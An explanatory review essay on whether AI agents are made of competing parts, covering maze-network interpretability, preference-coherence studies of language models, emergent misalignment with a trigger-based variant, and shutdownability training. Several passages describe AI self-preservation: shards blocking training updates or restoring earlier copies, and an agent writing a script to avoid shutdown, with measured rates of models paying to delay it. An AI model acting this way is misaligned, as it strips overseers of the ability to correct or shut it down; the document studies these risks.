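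Ainslie similarly explained willpower as the result of treating today's choice as a precedent for later ones. The tempted self would do even better, with a value of about 191, if it could take the £50 today and rely on every later self to wait. That would be defection, because it would break a rule while benefiting from the others keeping it. In a single choice with no rule to break, the later self just has a different preference.

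### When the whole gains at its parts' expense

Kulveit also wants to describe conflicts in which the larger agent, or *superagent*, gains agency at the expense of its subagents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he mentions a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal because loyalty serves its other goals. It might earn their loyalty with better pay, which could benefit both sides. Or it might make it harder for them to work elsewhere, which limits their options and leaves them worse off.

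He sees similar differences between people. Some suppress many of their motivations, which he calls an "internal dictatorship". He tries to get his own desires to cooperate and "trust the whole". He would like a theory that can express what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents, or for values to change in a way we would consider fair.

This is one reason he wants the theory to use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the contract isn't an agent, so the theory can't describe its beliefs or goals, or how it treats the voters. If the whole and its parts are both agents, we can ask the same questions about the whole that we asked about the finishing part: Does it have a goal of its own? Does it change its parts instead of persuading them? Does it leave them worse off than another available arrangement would? Does it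 do more of this as it becomes more powerful?

Not every restraint fails this test, because the test compares the result with an available arrangement. *Nmy* takes away *Dox*'s advantage, but the X chromosome that carries *Dox* still reaches half of the offspring, as it would under ordinary inheritance. Similarly, a developer who stops the finishing part from hiding cues lowers its average score from 10 to 7, the score it would get from honest bidding. If the developer instead let the permission part make every decision, the assistant would never send or even prepare a contract. The permission part would score 9 and the finishing part 0, so the finishing part would lose the share it had under an arrangement that both could accept. Whether this wrongs the finishing part depends on whether it has interests, and a shard that only responds to deadlines probably doesn't. The firm would be worse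 off either way, because nobody would be renewing its contracts.

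## Examining trained networks and language models

Someone has to find the finishing part inside the network before a developer can restrain it or give it a fair share. Researchers have found something like it in a small network that solves mazes. In language models, they have mostly studied the models' choices, which reveal more about how consistent a model's preferences are than about its parts.

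### Cheese or the corner

Hubinger and colleagues' red-door agent was imaginary, but Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a real network with a similar flaw. The network moved through a maze and earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the corner both led to the reward. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

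In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including Alex Turner of shard theory, studied what determines whether the network goes to the cheese or to the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the two separate. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model was right in 82.4 per cent, using only the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps through the maze. The model thus made over a third fewer errors, and the rest could be due to chance or to unmeasured features. Straight-line distance improved the predictions even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the network even when the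 walk to it was long. That fits shard theory's idea of an influence that particular surroundings trigger.

The researchers then looked at the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to action. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 channels, the high values marked the position of the cheese. To see whether these channels affected the choice, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The 11 per cent is a baseline for how often the replacement altered the move for reasons other than the cheese's position.

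Changing one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze. This worked less well for targets farther from the route to the corner, as one would expect if the corner still attracted the network. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

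The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and adding a similar vector for the corner made the corner more attractive. When they did both at once, both effects appeared without interfering with each other. As suggested in an earlier section, removing one influence while leaving the others intact would support the idea of shards, and this result comes close to doing that.

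This evidence isn't decisive, because subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as the network not perceiving any cheese, and an agent with a single valuer would also stop pursuing cheese it couldn't see. The channels may only hold information about the maze that a single evaluation uses later. The vectors also didn't work in both directions, as they would if each controlled the strength of a motive. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it seek the corner less.

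The maze network probably has more than one goal, and each goal's influence depends on context. Some evidence suggests that the goals have separate machinery, but there is no sign of defection. Mini and colleagues did not test whether the cheese circuits interfere with whatever draws the network to the corner, and their results give no reason to think they do.

### An agent built from four needs

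Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built the separate parts themselves in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their simulated agent moves around a grid with four resources in different places. It has four internal levels, comparable to food and water, which fall a little at each step and which it should keep near 5. One version is a single learner, rewarded for reducing a combined measure of how far the four levels are from 5. The other version has four learners, which each receive the same input as the single learner but are rewarded only according to their own level. Each of the four scores every possible move, and the agent normally takes the move with the highest total, much as the office assistant adds its shards' bids. Both versions have about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

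The single learner needed a long initial period of partly random moves to do well, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost no such period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module pursues its own resource, it brings the agent to places the other modules would not have led it to, and those modules learn from what happens there.

Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20 so that the agent could not change it. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

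The reward formula may explain part of this. The single learner's drive is the square root of the sum of the deviations, each raised to the fourth power. Suppose the first level is 4 below its target and the others are on target. Reducing the gap from 4 to 3 earns 4² − 3² = 7. Once the fourth level is stuck 15 above its target, the same improvement earns the single learner √(4⁴ + 15⁴) − √(3⁴ + 15⁴), or about 0.39, while the module for the first level still earns 7. A need that the single learner could do nothing about therefore cut its reward for meeting another need to about an eighteenth. A single learner whose reward was the sum of the four modules' rewards would not have this problem, and without a comparison against such a learner, the experiment doesn't show that the benefit comes from having four networks.

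*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later paper from the same project, reports similar advantages in changing environments and finds that modular agents cope well as the number of needs grows. Conflict between parts seems able to benefit the whole agent. But the researchers built the parts in, so neither paper shows that ordinary training would produce them. The modules also have little opportunity to defect, since each can only score moves and cannot change the others' scores.

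### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Researchers cannot yet trace a language model's motives in such detail, so many of them ask it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

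They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. The utility of each outcome *x* follows a bell curve with average μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The model should choose *x* over *y* with probability Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the probability is about 76 per cent. This function can treat an occasional reversal as noise, but it can't reproduce a stable cycle.

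The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Random choices would give 25 per cent, so this is much stronger evidence of an ordering than anything in May's experiment. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. This counts against a rule like Garrabrant's, under which a coin toss can be better than either result, at least for the lotteries the researchers tested.

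*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, including animals and public policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) looks at which real tasks models choose, rather than which descriptions they say they prefer, and also finds that coherence increases with capability. However, it cites another 2026 study of revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence.

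The evidence on completeness is weaker than the evidence on cycles. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how confidently and consistently a model chooses, but the model must answer "A" or "B" even if it has no preference. If it then always picks the first option, asking in both orders makes it choose each option 50 per cent of the time, as an indifferent model would. Only something like the small-improvement test could distinguish a lack of preference from indifference.

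Even a perfect ranking would not show that a model lacks parts, because shards whose activations never change also produce one. Some other results in *Utility Engineering* also provide limited evidence about parts. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fit a hyperbolic curve like Ainslie's, which predicts that people will break their resolutions. But one of the two rewards was always immediate, so the experiment could not show a preference reversing as both drew nearer. Larger models also disliked futures in which their strong preferences had reversed more than smaller models did, but an agent with one utility function would dislike such futures too, as discussed in the law-school example.

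### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that fitting a utility function to a fixed list shows much. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote a seven-step "ladder" for each, in which the feature that makes the outcome desirable grows from weak to strong, with the original outcome as the fourth step. They compared each step of 100 ladders with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose the ladder outcome at least as often after each improvement. A sequence of win rates such as 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48, because that is lower than the fourth.

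The results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show the share of sequences that passed, with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off and on:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less coherent than Mini in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are, and that coherence does not simply follow from capability.

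The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. A ladder has six steps up, and a single dip fails the sequence. If each step independently went the right way 95 per cent of the time, 74 per cent of sequences would pass, and if each did so 80 per cent of the time, only 26 per cent would. A model could therefore be quite predictable in single choices and still do badly on this test. The test is lenient in one respect, because a sequence also passes if the ladder outcome wins every time at every step, or never wins at all.

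A failure can also have several causes. The researchers interpret it as intransitivity, since the model prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but then chooses B over the improved A. That is sometimes right, but the model may instead have a gap in its preferences between the ladder outcome and the comparison. Forced to answer, it may hover around 50 per cent through several improvements and dip slightly on one of them. That sequence would fail even though the model's preferences contain no cycle, and the long flat stretch would be what the small-improvement test looks for. Comparing the shapes of the failed sequences would help distinguish the two causes, since a flat stretch followed by a rise suggests a gap, while a large drop that recurs in the same place suggests a cycle.

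It is also not entirely clear whose standard the ladders reflect. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, with human corrections, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each step was an improvement. The researchers discarded 46 of the 146 ladders because they failed these checks. A model with different but consistent values might still rank some steps differently. To detect this, the researchers also had each model compare a ladder's steps with one another.

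### The same choice in a different task

Most robustness tests change the wording of a question or the order of its options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task in which the model made its choice, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or simply answering the question. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices.

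In one experiment, language models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were more factual, life expectancy and democracy. The researchers tested every pair of contexts for each model and trait and found a statistically significant difference in 111 of 300 comparisons. At their threshold, about 15 would be expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15 of 60. On this evidence, greater capability did not make preferences more stable across contexts.

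They also fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in the different contexts. The broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within a category often changed. The rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o's exchange rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. A shift of that size would change this rate to about four to one or 25 to one, so the rate could depend heavily on the task the model is doing when it is measured.

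Noise is a poor explanation for the changes, because deployment context had a much larger effect than paraphrasing or sampling temperature. All five models also changed in the same way, moving towards countries of the Global South in video scripts and towards those of the Global North when they had no task. The office assistant would likewise produce a ranking that changes with the setting if a deadline changed its shards' activations.

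The model may instead be choosing the answer that suits each piece, since a video script has a different audience from a school essay. That could be one stable goal pursued in different circumstances. This explanation is more plausible for "better vibes" than for life expectancy, where the facts don't depend on the audience, but 31 per cent of comparisons on the factual traits also differed. Trhlik and colleagues describe the results as a family of stances that depend on context. That supports the idea of an agent without a single goal, but it doesn't show that each stance belongs to a different part of the network.

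Models also make choices that contradict their stated values. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's, even though its choices between lives imply that it does. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites work in which different models stated nearly identical values but often behaved inconsistently with them. A hidden part could be overruling the stated value, but it could equally be that training taught the model what to say about equality without changing how it compares two numbers of deaths. A hidden part would become more likely if researchers found that the model represented the value while choosing, and that something else prevented the value from influencing the choice.

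### Systematic and random errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues ask whether capable models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's error into *bias*, which is the same every time, and *variance*, which changes from one attempt to another. They call the share due to variance *incoherence*. They found that errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size depended on the task, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent.

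Suppose the office assistant ought to ask permission, and does so with probability *p*. If asking counts as 1 and not asking as 0, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The total error is their sum, 1 − *p*, so the incoherence, the fraction of the error due to variance, is *p*. An assistant that asks 95 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 95 per cent, and its lapses look like accidents. One that asks 10 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 10 per cent, and it seems to be aiming at something else.

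The answer depends on which attempts the researcher groups together. Suppose a quarter of requests open with a deadline, and the assistant always rushes those but asks about all the others. Over a month it asks 75 per cent of the time, so three-quarters of its error seems to be variance. If the researcher instead repeats a single request that has a deadline, all the error is bias. Two competing goals can therefore look like noise when different requests are analysed together. Repeating one exact request avoids this, and any remaining variation is good evidence of chance.

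But shards can still conflict even when chance determines the final action. If two shards push toward different actions with almost equal strength, a little randomness in the sampling will decide which action the assistant takes. Reducing that randomness would make the assistant consistent without removing either shard.

### Personas

Many researchers describe a language model as having learned a large number of characters, or *personas*, from its training text. Ajayi and colleagues review work suggesting that these personas correspond to stable patterns in the model's activations and so are more than a surface style. A hostile persona inside a helpful model resembles a misaligned part.

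Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger.

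Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Drori proposes for finding shards, to look for the cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* they describe a "toxic persona" feature, a direction in the model's activations. Strengthening it made an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model give fewer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

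These interventions show that the feature influences what the model does. But a direction in the activations could be either a part with a goal or a mode of the whole model, as a bad mood affects everything a person says without being a second person. The feature looks more like a mode when compared with the signs of a subagent. It seems to change the answers to many unrelated questions at once, and those answers seem to use the same knowledge and planning as the model's ordinary answers. No experiment has shown the feature itself planning, predicting what other features will do, or acting to stay active. The ease of retraining is also weak evidence for a mode, although a part with the goal of surviving retraining might have had no means of resisting it.

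The version with a trigger is closest to a shard, because it is a context-activated influence that grew from similar training examples. When active, it is misaligned with the designer, but it need not be deceiving another part of the model at that part's expense.

### Sharing information and sharing goals

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) describes a method that might seem able to find the parts directly. It looks for groups among several agents by measuring *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one agent's internal state reduces uncertainty about another's. The method treats the agents as points on a graph, with stronger links between pairs that share more information, and divides the graph in two where the links are weakest relative to the total strength of the links on each side.

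Suppose A and B share 3 units of information, C and D share 3, and every other pair shares 1. Separating A and B from C and D cuts four links with a total strength of 4. Separating A and C from B and D cuts links with a total strength of 8. The method picks the first division, which has the lower total. It uses an approximation based on an eigenvector of the graph, so researchers don't have to try every split. With larger groups, it can divide each half again.

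The researchers trained 12 small networks in three groups of four, rewarding each network for matching the choices of others in its group, with an extra reward for matching its partner. In four of five runs, the method's first division of the networks split none of the groups. Its later divisions identified all six pairs of partners in every run. When two networks swapped groups partway through training, the method found the new groups each time, even though rewards returned to their earlier level after a brief dip.

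In a control experiment, the researchers trained 12 agents separately, each to copy one of three fixed rules, so agents with the same rule behaved alike (98.4 per cent agreement) without ever interacting. Methods that grouped the agents by behaviour reported three coalitions. The new method correctly found none when each agent received its own random input during the measurement, but it reported the false coalitions when all the agents received the same input.

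That is a serious obstacle inside a single network, where every part responds to the same prompt and nobody can give the finishing part and the permission part unrelated inputs. Berg and colleagues did apply the method to the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. They treated its activations at the names Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave as four agents, and gave it texts that put the four people into two teams. The method recovered the teams in all five runs. When the text's labels conflicted with its account of who worked with whom, the method's grouping matched the labels. The method found the model's representation of teams in the text, and the researchers say this does not prove that the model contains coalitions.

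A more basic limit is that parts can share information without sharing goals. Suppose the permission part is equally likely to be active or inactive. The finishing part shares exactly one bit of information with it whether it always copies the permission part's state to help it or always does the opposite to thwart it. A part that opposes another may even track it more closely than a part that helps it. Dulberg and colleagues' four modules all receive the same grid and the same internal levels, but each serves a different need. If the developer found that a network's parts have access to common information, the developer could therefore conclude that the parts can coordinate. To learn what they coordinate for, the developer would have to change something and see what each part promotes.

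### What a test for defection would need

No study discussed here has tested all four criteria for defection in a single trained model. None has directly tested the second criterion, that a part acts on the decision process as well as through it.

| Criterion | Closest evidence inside one model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The part has a goal of its own | Edits to the maze network's cheese channels redirect it | Evidence that the channels plan, and do more than report where the cheese is |
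| It acts on the decision process | None | An effect on what another part perceives or how much it counts |
| The other parts lose compared with an available arrangement | None, since the needs-based agents had parts by design | Results for each part under honest and altered decisions |
| The effect grows with the part's relative capability | None, since studies of scale enlarge the whole model | A change in one part's capability while the others stay the same |

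Still, the technique used in the maze experiment could address the second criterion. Suppose researchers have found activations that represent the office assistant's push to finish and, later in the network, activations that represent the need for permission. They could give the assistant a request that needs permission and replace the finishing activations with ones from a relaxed request. If the finishing part only competes to determine the final choice, the replacement should change only that choice and leave the later representation of the need for permission the same. If the finishing part hides the cue that permission is needed, the replacement should make that representation stronger.

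They would also need a baseline like the one Mini and colleagues used, with replacement activations taken from a different request that is equally urgent. These replacements should leave the record almost unchanged. Without this comparison, a change in the record might mean only that the edit had disrupted the network.

Next, the researchers could restore the record that permission was needed while leaving the finishing part's direct influence on the action unchanged. If the assistant then asked for permission, hiding the cue would have caused the rushing. If it still rushed, the finishing part might have altered the record, but its direct influence would have been enough to cause the rushing anyway. The researchers would still need the earlier test of moving and rewording the cue to tell a goal from a blind habit.

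Researchers could first test a method on a network as small as the maze solver. They could build one version in which one circuit blocks information about the cheese from reaching another, and a second in which the two circuits only compete. Colleagues who don't know which version is which would then try to tell them apart using the method. If it fails here, where the answer is known, it would not be ready to use on an office assistant.

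## Judging whether the division will last

Suppose researchers did develop a method that passed this trial, and it showed that the office assistant's finishing and permission parts were competing honestly. The finding would apply only to the network they examined. Further training would change the parameters that make up the parts, and a more capable assistant might reflect on its own motives or even modify itself. The division could then take one of four courses:

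- The parts merge by agreement, and the assistant ends up with one ranking that suits both.
- One part displaces the other. If finishing tasks earns nearly all the reward, the permission shard may weaken until it never affects a choice.
- The division persists.
- A tolerable mixture turns into defection. The finishing part, which used to outbid the permission part, becomes capable enough to hide cues from it.

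Most of the arguments about which course to expect are thought experiments.

### A shard that protects itself

Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) imagines training an AI that starts to care about diamonds while it is still simple and still cares about them once it is very capable. Turner chose diamonds to avoid specifying human values. He isn't trying to build an AI that cares only about diamonds, and he expects many of his details to be wrong.

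The network first learns to predict large amounts of data, then to imitate people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds. It therefore has a concept of a diamond before it receives any reward. Developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. A simple change to the network that fits these rewards would make it approach an object whenever its concept of a diamond is active. Turner wants this to happen early, while the network has no information about its training and so cannot fake the right behaviour.

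The tasks then become harder, including mazes and games of chess, but each one ends near a diamond, so the diamond shard gains strength from every task while a maze-solving shard gains it only from mazes. The developers also reward the AI for choosing a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds over a certainty of two, so that it cares about how many it gets. Other shards also form, including one for gaining power and weaker ones for reward and human approval. Turner accepts this as long as the diamond shard is the strongest.

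Eventually the AI understands its training well enough to predict *value drift*, a change in its values over time. If it bases most of its choices on diamonds, it will reject any plan that would make it care less about them, because such a plan leads to fewer diamonds. It might restore an earlier copy of itself when it detects drift, limit how active each shard can become, or block some of the training updates. Part of the risk of drift comes from its own shards. Training keeps strengthening the power-seeking shard because power is useful in many tasks. Turner also imagines an "internal coup" in which some shards suddenly steer the AI towards a self-modification that favours them.

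These protections would preserve a bad shard as well as a good one. If the office assistant's finishing shard were in charge when the assistant learned to block updates, the developer could no longer correct that shard by training.

Turner's story ends with the AI's shards merging, which he calls a values handshake. Suppose the AI goes to look at a nearby diamond and so misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more. It could have acquired the 100 first and still looked at the nearby one afterwards. A policy of taking the brief chance first would serve both the shard for acquiring diamonds and the shard for seeing them. In the story, the AI adopts a series of such improvements, each serving both shards, until it has a single stable utility function.

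However, only the shards that are active at the time take part in the handshake. The office assistant, for example, prefers to rush when a deadline comes up but to ask when the supplier's name does. If it made its current weights permanent during a rushed morning, it would always rush, though the same procedure an hour later might have made it always ask. A fair merger would have to account for how often each context arises, and nothing in the story guarantees that it would.

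### Which shards survive reflection

Nate Soares, the MIRI researcher who persuaded Wentworth that committees miss gains, doubted that the AI's desire for diamonds would survive. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), he argued that an AI trained only to approach diamonds would never learn to think. Training it on harder tasks would reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. It might also come to care about glittering things or being near diamonds, instead of diamonds themselves.

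Soares's main objection concerns reflection. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but it may not be the feeling that remains after the person thinks it over. Soares expects the result to depend heavily on how a mind settles such conflicts, and sees no reason why an AI with many shards should end up valuing diamonds.

Turner replied that his harder tasks do require thinking, and that the AI could care about glitter in addition to diamonds. He also argued that an AI that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result would not, on reflection, adopt a utility function that produces none. He agreed that a shard can lose its place if it is strong only in narrow contexts and other shards oppose it while the AI is reflecting. But he distinguished shards with opposed aims from shards that merely compete for resources. For example,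 an AI that wants both staples and diamonds could make staples from one kind of comet and diamonds from another.

Each argument depends on an untested claim about what happens during reflection. Turner's argument requires the diamond shard to be active during reflection, as well as when the AI is walking through a maze. Soares's argument requires the outcome to be so sensitive that a strong diamond shard offers little protection. One commenter expected the final utility function to depend mainly on the few shards most closely tied to reflection, such as one for seeking power. Another suggested treating reflection as one more context and rewarding the AI when it concludes in favour of diamonds. Researchers could try this on current models, although a model that understood its training might state the rewarded conclusion without accepting it.

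In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen mentions nihilism as a counterexample to the claim that shards resist their own removal, because many philosophically inclined teenagers go through a nihilist phase, but he adds that the phase quickly ends. This is at most a hint that human values can recover after reflection has disturbed them.

A commenter on Turner's proposal questioned an earlier step, in which a shard that forms early must shape what the network learns later. Each training update strengthens every input that would have helped, which could include rivals of the diamond shard. The commenter suspected that early learning matters less in larger networks because each update changes them less, but acknowledged that larger networks usually receive more data, which could offset the smaller changes. This suspicion is easier to test than the claims about reflection, because researchers could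 train networks of several sizes on the same tasks in different orders and compare the results.

### Requirements for a plan based on shards

Thomas Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022) lists what must be true for such a plan to work. In his version, developers first learn how rewards produce particular behaviours in current models. They then train a powerful model to have strong *corrigibility* shards, which lead it to let people modify it. Finally, they scale the model up and let its shards settle into stable values. Kwa drew up the list with David Udell in a few hours and says he is fairly unconfident about it.

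Several of the requirements concern the last stage. One is that no small group of shards eliminates the rest as the model grows. Another is that the shards bargain with each other, which developers might be able to predict, before the model begins philosophical reflection that developers can't predict.

Kwa describes three ways in which a corrigibility shard could lose out:

- The model enters a new situation that no longer contains the cues that activate the shard.
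- The shard has a goal but does nothing to protect it, so other shards overwrite it.
- Training limits the shard's intelligence while other shards keep getting smarter.

The third is the clearest way an agent with several motivations could come to defect. The office assistant's permission shard could lose its influence without changing, because a better planner would find more ways around it. This assumes that training can make one shard smarter without also improving the other. If both use the same planner, as shards do by default, improving it helps both.

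A division that lasts could also cause problems. Kwa imagines a model in which some shards search for effective plans and others reject any plan that works against people. As the search becomes more powerful, the rejecting shards will accept a smaller share of the plans it finds, and the model may end up doing nothing useful.

Kwa doubts that bargaining between shards explains how human values form. He attributes his own concern for animals partly to its status in his culture, partly to abstract reasoning, and partly to a month as a vegan, after which he trusted his intuitions more. He can't reduce this to one shard defeating another. If AI values also form in several ways, watching the balance of power between shards will not be enough to judge whether the division will last.

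### When a broader value absorbs narrower ones

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes one of these other ways, *value systematisation*, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may then decide that it matters only for its effects, and start lying when it is useful.

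The office assistant's motivations to "finish tasks" and "ask permission" could both become cases of a broader goal, either "do what the manager would want" or "avoid complaints from the manager". With either goal, it would ask about most contracts, but with the second it would stop asking whenever the manager was unlikely to find out.

Ngo thinks agents balance simplicity against *conservatism*, which means keeping the values they already have. He suspects AI systems will be more conservative than people, because they have more capacity and data and so less need to simplify. Values can also become narrower. If an AI learned to acquire resources but was then trained only on tasks where money was the sole resource, it might end up caring only about money. Ngo thinks this narrowing could sometimes be helpful, since training might discard a hidden goal that rarely affects what the AI does.

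One reader asked why a mind that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W, when it could use W as a shortcut and still check its plans against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that the old values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, and that capable minds will notice this and try to correct it. The reader replied that people with conflicting rules still make a choice, so one could model them as maximising the sum of two utility functions. But as the small-improvement test shows, an agent can choose without having a ranking. Another reader suggested that a mind could settle conflicts one at a time and build up exceptions, as chess players do, without adopting a broader value, in which case the division would persist.

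Ngo accepts that his account is very speculative, and in 2023 he knew of no clear example in an AI system. The closest parallel he offered was *grokking*, in which a network that already fits its training data suddenly generalises much better after further training. Grokking shows that networks can move from many special cases to one rule, but it concerns skills rather than values, so it does not show that their motives can change in the same way.

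### Keeping a gap on purpose

A developer might also want a gap in an agent's preferences to last. Elliott Thornley has argued that agents with such gaps can avoid money pumps, and he wants to use a gap to stop AI systems from resisting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the assumptions behind one of his earlier results, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't mind in itself whether anyone has tampered with its off button. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to achieve more by staying on will tend to favour preventing shutdown. This and similar theorems also assume complete preferences, so Thornley gives up completeness.

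In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A *trajectory* is everything an agent does until someone shuts it down, and its length is how long that takes. Suppose an AI is preparing an analysis. If it shuts down after 50,000 steps, its work can score 5 or 3 out of 10, and after 100,000 steps it can score 9 or 7. A POST agent is non-unitary but needs no subagents. It prefers 5 to 3 and 9 to 7, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so having no preference means that the agent chooses at random between the short run that scores 5 and the long run that scores 9.

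An agent that resisted shutdown at random would be useless. But agents can rarely choose exactly how long they will run, and their actions usually only change the probabilities of different run lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies *Neutrality*, which means roughly that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

Suppose an AI has a 65 per cent chance of being shut down after 60,000 steps, when its work would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of being shut down after 110,000 steps, when it would score 9. Its expected score is 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1. The AI can spend time writing a script that keeps it running, which changes the chances to 25 and 75 per cent but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score writes the script.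 A neutral agent compares the scores at each length separately, and it does not write the script because the score would be 2 lower at both lengths.

A neutral agent might still influence its shutdown when it can do so without giving anything up. It might also create other agents, if that helps however long it runs. A defender of the proposal admitted this in a discussion of the experiments, but argued that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing.

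### Training agents not to care about length

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced DReST, a reward for training such agents. The agent faces the same situation many times. Its reward is its score divided by the best score available for the length it chose, so the 5 and the 9 in the example both earn 1. The reward then shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. Suppose there are two rounds and a repeat earns 0.9. An agent that always picks the long run earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. One that tosses a coin in each round earns 1.9 half the time and 2 half the time, or 1.95 on average. If the agent can't tell what it chose before, it can't alternate, so choosing at random is best.

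Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried this on larger networks and on language models. Their first networks collected coins in a grid, where pressing a button would delay shutdown. The researchers scored how randomly each network chose between two run lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same one to 1 if it chose both equally often. The two types of network they trained scored 0 with ordinary rewards, and 0.75 and 0.77 with DReST. In new grids, the DReST networks also collected 11 and 17 per cent more of the coin value available for their chosen length than the networks trained with ordinary rewards, perhaps because randomness kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

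An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported perfect randomness scores of 1.00 for two language models. In October 2026 the researchers announced that these results came partly from the order in which the options appeared. They repeated the experiments with four other models, randomizing the order of the options and having the models reason briefly before each answer. The new scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. A fair coin would average only about 0.90 on this measure. The models still chose the better work for a given length almost every time.

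The researchers then asked the models whether they would pay to change when shutdown happened, as in the example of the script. No training question had involved probabilities. According to the revised results, the models chose to pay in the following percentages of answers:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DReST | Ordinary, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
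| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
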